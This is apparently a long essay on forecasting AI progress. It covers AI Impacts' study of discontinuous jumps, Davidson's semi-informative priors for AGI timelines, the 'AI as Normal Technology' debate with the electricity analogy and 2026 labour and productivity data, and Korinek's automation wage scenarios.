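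The team deliberately looked for trends that might contain jumps and, according to Discover, offered outsiders $50 to $500 for strong examples. Jumps are therefore more common in its sample than among ordinary technologies, and Katja Grace treats the share of trends with a jump as an upper bound.

For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and worked out how many years of ordinary progress the record had skipped. If the longest bridge span has grown by five metres a year, and a bridge built a year after the last record is 605 metres longer, that is 121 years of progress in one year, or a jump of 120 years. They called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

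Ten events passed both tests. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts calculated that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth 2,085 years of progress in the speed of a short message. Grace's post gives several ways to express the overall frequency:

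| Measure | Large, robust jumps |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 32% |
| Chance per trend per year | 0.1% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% |
| Share of all progress | 14% |

These figures can give very different answers about AI. A rate of 0.1 per cent a year implies a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in any one measure of AI ability over ten years. If that measure gets 20 new records in the same decade, a rate of 1.4 per cent per record implies a chance of about 25 per cent. The yearly rate is surely too low for AI, because it comes from trends that moved slowly for centuries. The share of progress is a better guide for a fast-moving field. It suggests that a given level of ability has about a 14 per cent chance of arriving in a large jump, and probably less after allowing for how the team chose its trends.

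Even this figure is of little use for judging the jumps that would worry a government, because AI Impacts measured jumps in years of past progress, and in AI a year of progress is already enormous. If METR's time horizons rose a thousandfold overnight, from 27 hours to about 14 years of full-time work, the jump would equal only three years of progress at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. That is too small to count even as a moderate jump, which AI Impacts defined as more than ten years of progress.

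The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady trend. But the size of British warships had been following an accelerating curve like Roodman's. The warship curve projected infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. The ship lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger one for four decades.

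Grace found no large jump in either of the two AI trends in the collection. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network behind a famous advance in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Two trends are a small sample, but they show that a celebrated breakthrough need not be a large jump in measured performance.

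A jump in the measurements can have little practical effect. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a long report sooner, and the cable failed after about a month. More often, though, a jump marked the start of further change. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden leap in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and planners should not assume that progress will stall until the old trend catches up.

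Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to do it without stopping. The record speed then roughly quadrupled in 1919, a jump that AI Impacts (2015) put at 351 years of progress for military cargo. AI could behave in the same way if employers cannot hand over a whole job until a system can reliably do every part of it. The Atlantic record alone would have given forecasters no warning of the similar jump caused by intercontinental missiles in 1957, but Grace thinks that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted it, because a rocket that can cross an ocean has to be very fast.

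## Estimating AGI from decades of failed attempts

A forecaster can compare AGI with major economic transformations, other ambitious research goals, or unsolved problems in mathematics, and each comparison gives a different base rate. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) combines several of these comparisons in one estimate. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, and who has since heard only how much effort goes into AI research each year and that nobody has yet built AGI. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

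Davidson's estimate is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence. He deliberately leaves out how AI systems work and how good they have become. He also sets a high bar by defining AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule in effect adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, so after three sunrises in three days, the chance of a fourth is 4 in 5. The simple proportion, 3 out of 3, would make the fourth sunrise certain, which is far too confident.

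For AGI, each year of research is a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The imaginary trials add one success and one failure, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of success.

Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule starts with an unrealistically high chance of success. In 1956, when the only trials were the two imaginary ones, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99 per cent. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, and a forecast should not depend on whether one counts in months or years.

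### A lower first-year chance

Davidson's solution is to keep the one imaginary success and add more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300. The chance over any later period follows in four steps:

1. After *n* real failures, the record holds 300 + *n* trials and one success. The chance that next year fails too is (299 + *n*) ÷ (300 + *n*).
2. Another failure makes the record one trial longer, so the chance that the following year also fails is (300 + *n*) ÷ (301 + *n*).
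3. The chance that *m* years in a row all fail is the product of *m* such fractions. The top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the one before, which leaves (299 + *n*) ÷ (299 + *n* + *m*).
4. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

chance of AGI within *m* years = *m* ÷ (299 + *n* + *m*)

With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the probability of AGI in that time is 16 ÷ (64 + 16 + 299), or about 4 per cent. Replacing 299 with 1 gives the 20 per cent from Laplace's rule.

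The estimate depends almost entirely on the chance of success assumed for the first year. The lower that chance, the less a forecaster learns from failure. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66 under Laplace's rule, but only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364 under Davidson's version, because someone who expected AGI to be hard is not surprised that it hasn't arrived. Davidson also tried assuming half an imaginary success instead of one, which makes each real failure count double, but this lowers the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

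### Four reference classes

Davidson called the prior "semi-informative" because he chose its inputs using common sense and a little history. He used four reference classes to estimate the chance of success in the first year.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
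| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten candidates, with fewer than one expected to arrive every 20 years | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year | About 1/170 | Least |

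The formula turns a judgement about a class into a first-year chance. Davidson judged from the first class that a serious field might have a 25 per cent chance of reaching a central goal within 100 years. That corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300, since 100 ÷ (299 + 100) is about a quarter. He set this estimate low to allow for the fields that failed, because his list contains only successes. The third class is a check on the method. If a forecaster gave every ambitious technology of 2020 a generous first-year chance, the forecasts together would imply implausibly many inventions.

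The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson considered all four arguments weak and combined them by judgement. He chose a central figure of 1/300 and a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His central figure depends as much on his caution as on the historical record. A plain average of the three point estimates in the table (1/300, 1/50 and 1/170) would have been about 1/100, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 9 per cent.

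### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore tried a version in which a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the total work AI researchers have done. This definition allows for diminishing returns, since each new trial takes more work than the last.

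He assumed that a normal research field grows by 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and that AI research grows by 11 per cent, based on the number of published papers. At these rates, one year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 failures become about 160 and the 16 remaining years contain about 40 trials, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40 ÷ (299 + 160 + 40), or 8 per cent.

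In a third version, a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing fell about 100-billion-fold, and Davidson expected a further 100-fold fall by 2036. The largest training run of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, cost about $4.6 million. He considered a cautious case in which spending on one run reaches $100 million by 2036 and an aggressive case in which it reaches $100 billion.

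To compare computing power with research, Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for the same result 44-fold in seven years, or between five and six halvings. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. This gives a probability of AGI of 7 per cent in the cautious case and 13 per cent in the aggressive one. Other variants used rough estimates of the computation in a human brain up to the age of 30, or in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. His average across these approaches was 15 per cent.

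### The weighted estimate

Davidson then gave each version a weight, and set aside some weight for the possibility that AGI can never be built.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year chance | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
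| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These are the weights for 1956. Each year without AGI shifts weight from the versions that made early success likely to those that made it unlikely, so a more optimistic starting view can lead to a more pessimistic forecast. Suppose that in 1956 someone put 80 per cent on Laplace's rule and 20 per cent on AGI being impossible. Laplace's rule gives such a high chance of early success that by 2020, with no AGI, this person would be more than 90 per cent sure AGI was impossible and would give it less than a 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. If they had started with a first-year chance of 1/100 instead of 1/2, their 2020 forecast for 2036 would be 6 per cent.

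### Rolling the estimate forward to 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version will include 70 failures, with ten years left before the end of 2036. The chance of AGI in those ten years is then 10 ÷ (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 per cent. Most of the fall from 4.2 per cent comes from the shorter period. At the end of 2020, the chance for the following ten years was 2.7 per cent, so six more years without AGI would lower the ten-year forecast only slightly.

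Yet AI was improving quickly by the end of that period, as METR's time horizons show. The formula counts a year in which AI learned to do a programmer's daily work as one failure, the same as a year with no progress. Counting computing power instead of years doesn't solve the problem, because training a much larger system that falls short of AGI adds many failures at once. Training runs have already reached $100 million, Davidson's cautious figure for 2036, so many of the trials he expected by then have already failed. In a similar calculation, he found that his weighted estimate would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

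Knowledge of partial progress can easily outweigh everything else in the method. Suppose a forecaster knew that AGI still needed three independent breakthroughs, each with the same 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 that Laplace's rule gave in 2020. The chance of getting all three by then would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If only one were missing, it would be 20 per cent. Davidson knew that some people considered partial progress the most important evidence, but he left it out because he wanted a starting point that did not depend on contested judgements about how far the field has come.

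The prior is still useful because it shows how strong the other evidence must be. A chance of 2.6 per cent means odds of about 37 to 1 against. To raise that to an even chance, a forecaster must believe that recent progress is about 37 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not. From 8 per cent, the factor is only about 12. People who expect AGI within a few years are making a claim at least this strong, and the record since 2020 makes it much easier to defend than it was when Davidson wrote. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) reviewed forecasting models for the research group Epoch AI and found that the inside-view models already predicted shorter timelines than the outside-view ones. They rated Davidson's the best of the outside-view models.

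### Disputes over the start date and the classes

One can argue for a start date later or earlier than 1956. Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000, so earlier failures may be weak evidence about what is possible now. But people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. With a first-year chance of 1/300, starting in 2000 raises the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Starting in 5000 BC cuts it to 0.2 per cent, but that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was about 3 per cent. The start date matters more if the first-year chance is higher. At 1/100, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate from 9 to 12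 per cent.

The reference classes are harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) warns that choosing different ones would change the result a lot. Reviewers suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation or turning lead into gold, which would make the first-year chance much lower. Davidson answers that AGI is a central aim of an established science, that most experts consider it feasible, and that humans prove general intelligence is possible. These are good reasons not to group AGI with alchemy, but they don't show which reference class to use instead.

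In the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere raised the opposite worry, that the estimate might count past failures twice. People call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so that label could lower the first-year chance before the 65 failures lower the estimate again. Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth founders had been very optimistic, and he was inclined to stay with Laplace's rule. Davidson replied that a machine able to do nearly all human work would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but he conceded that hindsight might have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative.

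A more basic objection is that research does not consist of separate trials with a constant chance of success. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* doubted that a "first trial" could have a sensible probability, and called the method "useless". Treating the first year as no less promising than later ones is certainly unrealistic. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely, while keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25 per cent. The estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with a hundred, because the probability removed from the early years had to go into later ones. How the probability is spread over the century therefore matters less than the judgement that AGI had a one in four chance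 of arriving within it.

Davidson set the final weights by intuition and published a calculator so that readers could enter their own. His low and high estimates differ by a factor of 18, and quoting only the 8 per cent hides that range. His conclusion that decades of failure cannot by themselves make AGI very unlikely holds for a wide range of inputs. Laplace's rule, under which those failures lower the estimate the most, still gives 12 per cent for the ten years after 2026. To get below 1 per cent, a forecaster who uses calendar years has to start with a first-year chance of about 1/1,000, which amounts to believing, before anyone had tried, that AGI would probably take a thousand years.

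## AI as a normal technology: the comparison with electricity

Davidson's reference classes concern how long an invention takes to arrive, not how long it then takes to change the economy. Electricity took about 40 years to change American factories. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to follow a similar course. They published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027, and many readers took the two as rival forecasts.

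"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The paper says AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but predicts that the change will take decades and that people will stay in control throughout.

### Four stages, each with its own delay

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. The table draws on Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

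| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | A code editor with built-in AI | Studies of how much it helps users | AI that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
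| Diffusion | Highly personalised services | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts with the gap between tests and work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which suits a language model, and practising lawyers do much more than recall what they have memorised. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work, so benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is.

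They also argue that in many fields AI can improve only through use. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), a Second Thoughts commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars took some 20 years because the company had to test each version on real roads. If most work is more like driving than chess, inventors have to wait for adoption, which has its own delays.

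Safety is one cause of delay in adopting AI. The American company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. People also use new tools sparingly at first. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

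Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would let AI bypass these delays. They think chance affects events like elections so much that trained people already forecast them about as well as possible. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world politics, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. On this view, more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

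Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's favourite warning against using AI's abilities to predict its effect on jobs is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect (2025) that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did in 2016.

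The essay is partly advice, which makes it harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor want firms and regulators to keep people in charge of important decisions. If hospitals let AI treat patients unsupervised next year, their prediction would be wrong, but their advice might still be right.

### Why factories gained little at first

The comparison with electricity comes mainly from the economic historian Paul David. In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

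Electric lamps appeared in 1879 and the first power stations in 1881. By 1899, electric light had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. The motors' share passed 50 per cent around 1920. Most of the productivity gain in factories came during the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, these factories had many floors stacked around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. An owner who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor kept this arrangement and saved little.

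In the 1900s and 1910s, many factory owners added motors to their existing shafts, a system called group drive. The old belts and engines often stayed in place as spare capacity, so owners had more equipment but not much more output, which reduced measured productivity. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and repair one section without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and equipment.

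Factories were slow to electrify even though engineers understood the potential by 1900. Unit drive worked best in a new building, and scrapping a steam-powered factory that still ran well made no sense. The best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries such as tobacco and metal products, while other industries waited for their old buildings to wear out. Few architects and engineers knew how to design the new factories, and they learned one site at a time. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

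*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, which David wrote with Gavin Wright, measures the eventual gain. Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for more than 25 years, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by an average of 6 per cent a year. David could link about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

Other technologies had different delays. According to the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his engine. The delay was shorter for computers, with American productivity growth picking up around 1995, about 25 years after the first microprocessors.

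If AI's delay is between 25 and 60 years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the large gains will arrive between 2047 and 2082. But each past delay was roughly a third shorter than the one before. If that trend continues, AI's delay will be about 16 years and the gains will arrive in the late 2030s. Three cases are too few to show which calculation is better, and counting from an earlier breakthrough in AI would make all of these dates earlier.

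### The reference class problem

Electricity is only one possible comparison. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to three inventions, and other writers compare it to larger events. Each comparison fits AI in some way, but they lead to very different futures.

| Compare AI with | Because AI | Implied future |
|---|---|---|
| The light bulb | Does certain tasks better | Productivity grows faster until everyone has it, then growth returns to normal |
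| The dynamo | Has uses throughout the economy | Little gain for decades, then a long surge as firms reorganise |
| The microscope | Helps researchers make discoveries | Faster growth for as long as discoveries keep coming |
| The Industrial Revolution | Could replace thought as engines replaced muscle | The whole economy moves to a much higher rate of growth |
| A more capable species | Could act on its own and outcompete people | People lose control, perhaps quickly |

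Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, objects that people pick the reference class that gives the answer they want. Someone who expects slow change will compare AI to the dynamo, and someone who fears extinction will compare it to a new species. Neither can refute the other, because the outside view has no rule for choosing between reference classes.

Robin Hanson defended the outside view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that people should rely on concepts already tested on many past cases, such as economic growth and the spread of innovations, and distrust concepts devised for a single future event. Someone who rejects every precedent still needs some basis for prediction, and Kahneman's curriculum team forecast badly when its members relied on their own plans. Hanson's version doesn't always favour cautious forecasts, since his work on growth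 modes led him to suggest that the economy could double within weeks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of AI 2027, thinks the term "outside view" causes much of the trouble. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he lists things that people had called the outside view in conversation, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class. He argued that the evidence for reference classes therefore lent undeserved credibility to other methods, some of them little more than intuition.

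Kokotajlo asks people to stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they are using. He would call a comparison an analogy if it has few cases or only loose similarities, and he credits Yudkowsky with the point that a true reference class must meet a higher standard. One reviewer of the post thought banning the term went too far, because the distinction between inside and outside views had often been useful, and suggested asking people what they meant instead. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. His advice seems right for arguments about AI, where "the outside view" can mean anything from Davidson's calculation to a feeling that the future will be ordinary.

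By this standard the dynamo is an analogy, even with steam and computers added, since three cases are far too few for Flyvbjerg's method. An analogy can still be useful evidence, and a few checks make it harder to choose one for its answer:

- Identify what caused the earlier outcome, and ask whether the same cause is present now.
- See whether several different classes support the same conclusion.
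- Include the failures. Electricity is a famous success, but people also made grand claims for the Segway scooter and 3D printers.
- Try the comparison on a case with a known outcome. In 1990, a 40-year delay would have suggested that computers would pay off around 2010, about 15 years too late.

The causes of electricity's slow adoption apply only partly to AI. Offices do not need new buildings to use AI, and hundreds of millions of people can try a new model on the day of its release. But a firm that adds AI to one step of an unchanged process is in much the same position as a factory with group drive. David also warned that a firm's records and procedures, unlike its buildings, do not wear out. Offices are therefore not forced to replace them and could take even longer to reorganise than factories did.

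The histories of steam, electricity and computers all suggest that large gains from a new technology come only after people reorganise their work. The gains were delayed mainly because people had to do the reorganising themselves. If an AI system could redesign a company and then run it, that cause of delay would be gone, and these precedents would be a poor guide.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

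*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to buy it, connect it to its computers and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion can ask a chatbot, much as a lawyer might ask a paralegal. Because AI resembles a human assistant in some ways, it fits into existing work more easily than an electric motor fitted into a factory built for steam.

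The team also expects AI companies to be the most important early users, since they know the technology well and face little regulation. If they use it to build superintelligence, that system could help governments and firms cut their own red tape. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so the team concludes that the 20-year delay in self-driving cars came from how much data AI systems have needed so far, and that the amount needed could fall.

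The argument about bold users is strongest where firms compete, because a law firm that saves money with AI can take clients from one that refuses to use it. The argument is much weaker where everybody depends on one cautious institution. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. A bold airline cannot modernise the air traffic control system on its own.

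The two sides disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The questions in these studies differed, and neither figure measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of AI.

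In November 2025 both teams signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Three of the signers had spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people can usually move to other tasks when AI automates theirs. They also agree that the results will not be normal if companies build and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

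Both teams thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. They agreed that nobody should let current AI systems control critical infrastructure and that governments should watch for a company making very rapid progress in secret.

The two sides disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the world's pace. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The three AI 2027 authors who signed had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. They might not agree to that today, because the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts much earlier by November 2026.

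Choosing a reference class requires first judging what AI will be able to do. If it remains a tool that people must build their work around, the dynamo is a good comparison, but the history of electricity cannot show whether AI will remain such a tool.

### Slow diffusion and the evidence of 2026

AI has reached people quickly. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people in the world, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. A year earlier it had just over 800 million. Electric light, by contrast, had reached 3 per cent of American homes after two decades.

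Narayanan and Kapoor can accept these numbers, because they distinguish between having access to a technology and reorganising work around it. They note in the guide that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. The user numbers show that AI does not need the slow physical roll-out that held electricity back, but both sides already agreed on that.

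Investment figures also fit both views. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres, the equivalent of power stations, has raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent counting the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs that AI has made anyone more productive "debatable and not large".

US output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). This is at the low end of the range for the past two years, so there is no sign of a surge. But the use that Americans made of AI in 2024 implied a total gain in labour productivity of only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. The AI 2027 team also expects gradual effects before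 strong AGI. The weak figure is evidence against the view that chatbots alone would transform the economy, but neither team held that view.

Employment figures are harder to reconcile with the idea of slow change. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Firms mostly stopped hiring rather than laying people off. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but the decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic probably explain at least the early part of the decline. Even if AI had caused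 the whole shortfall, that would be only about 1 per cent of American jobs.

Software provides the best test, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. This resembles group drive, in that one part of the process runs much faster while testing, review and decisions about what to build slow the rest. Careless code does not seem to be the whole explanation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers whose firm had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled it, and the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

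These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why gains are slow, but they support their timescale less clearly. A 30 per cent rise in releases within a few years is already more than factories gained from their first two decades of electricity. It's also too early to infer much from a slow start. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies. On the AI 2027 view, the years before strong AGI should look much like this.

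The two views lead to different predictions about the gap between coding and releases. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it will close slowly, as firms change how they review, test and sell software. If AI takes over those steps too, releases could catch up within a year or two without firms having to reorganize. Economists could measure the same kind of gap in other professions, for instance by comparing how many contracts lawyers draft with how many deals their clients complete.

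AI companies are another source of evidence, because they face the fewest barriers to using AI. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic fits AI 2027 better than the slower view. But both teams had agreed that automating part of AI research would speed it up somewhat, so some acceleration with people still in charge does not refute the slower view. Continued acceleration would be much harder to reconcile with it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.

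The most direct evidence against the electricity comparison would come from ordinary workplaces. Suppose an insurer gave an AI system the same introduction as a new employee, and within a month it was handling claims reliably without special software or a redesigned office. If many firms could do the same, most of the product development and reorganisation would be unnecessary, and these are the main reason to expect a delay of decades.

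## Economists' scenarios for output and wages

In an economic model, a scenario is a set of values for the inputs nobody knows, such as how many tasks machines will be able to do and by when. The economist chooses these values, and the model's equations then give the path of output and wages. By changing a few inputs, the economist can describe a future in which firms slowly reorganise around AI or one in which AI takes over the work.

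### Korinek's three scenarios

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Anton Korinek (2023) offered policymakers three scenarios. In the first, business as usual, AI automates some mental work, but displaced workers move into jobs that are on average more productive. In the second, AI becomes able to do every human work task after 20 years, and in the third, after five. Korinek took these dates from Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Hinton's earlier forecast about radiologists had been wrong, but Korinek needed only a range that a serious expert would defend.

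The scenarios rest on two views of the human brain. One is that people can always move on to harder tasks, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. The other is that the brain is a computer of limited power, so it can only do tasks up to a certain level of difficulty, which machines will eventually reach.

Korinek gave each scenario more than a 10 per cent chance, whereas GO-Science refused to give any odds. But his three minimums leave up to 70 per cent unassigned, and nobody could score them for accuracy. They were enough to support his argument that governments should prepare for several outcomes, as investors do. He wanted governments to test their taxes and welfare systems against all three scenarios, and perhaps to introduce a small basic income that they could raise if wages fell.

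### How automation raises wages and then lowers them

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) build a mathematical model that divides work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially as computing improves, and only people can do those above it.

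The tasks also depend on one another. A lecture needs both slides and answers to questions, and extra slides can't make up for missing answers. Economists measure how easily one task can substitute for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, an unlimited supply of some tasks still produces only limited output. Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5.

A small economy shows what follows. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, and a machine does as much work as a person on any task it can do at all. If *m* is the share of tasks that machines can do, their equations give:

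output per worker = 1 ÷ (*m*²/10 + (1 − *m*)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1 − *m*))²

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

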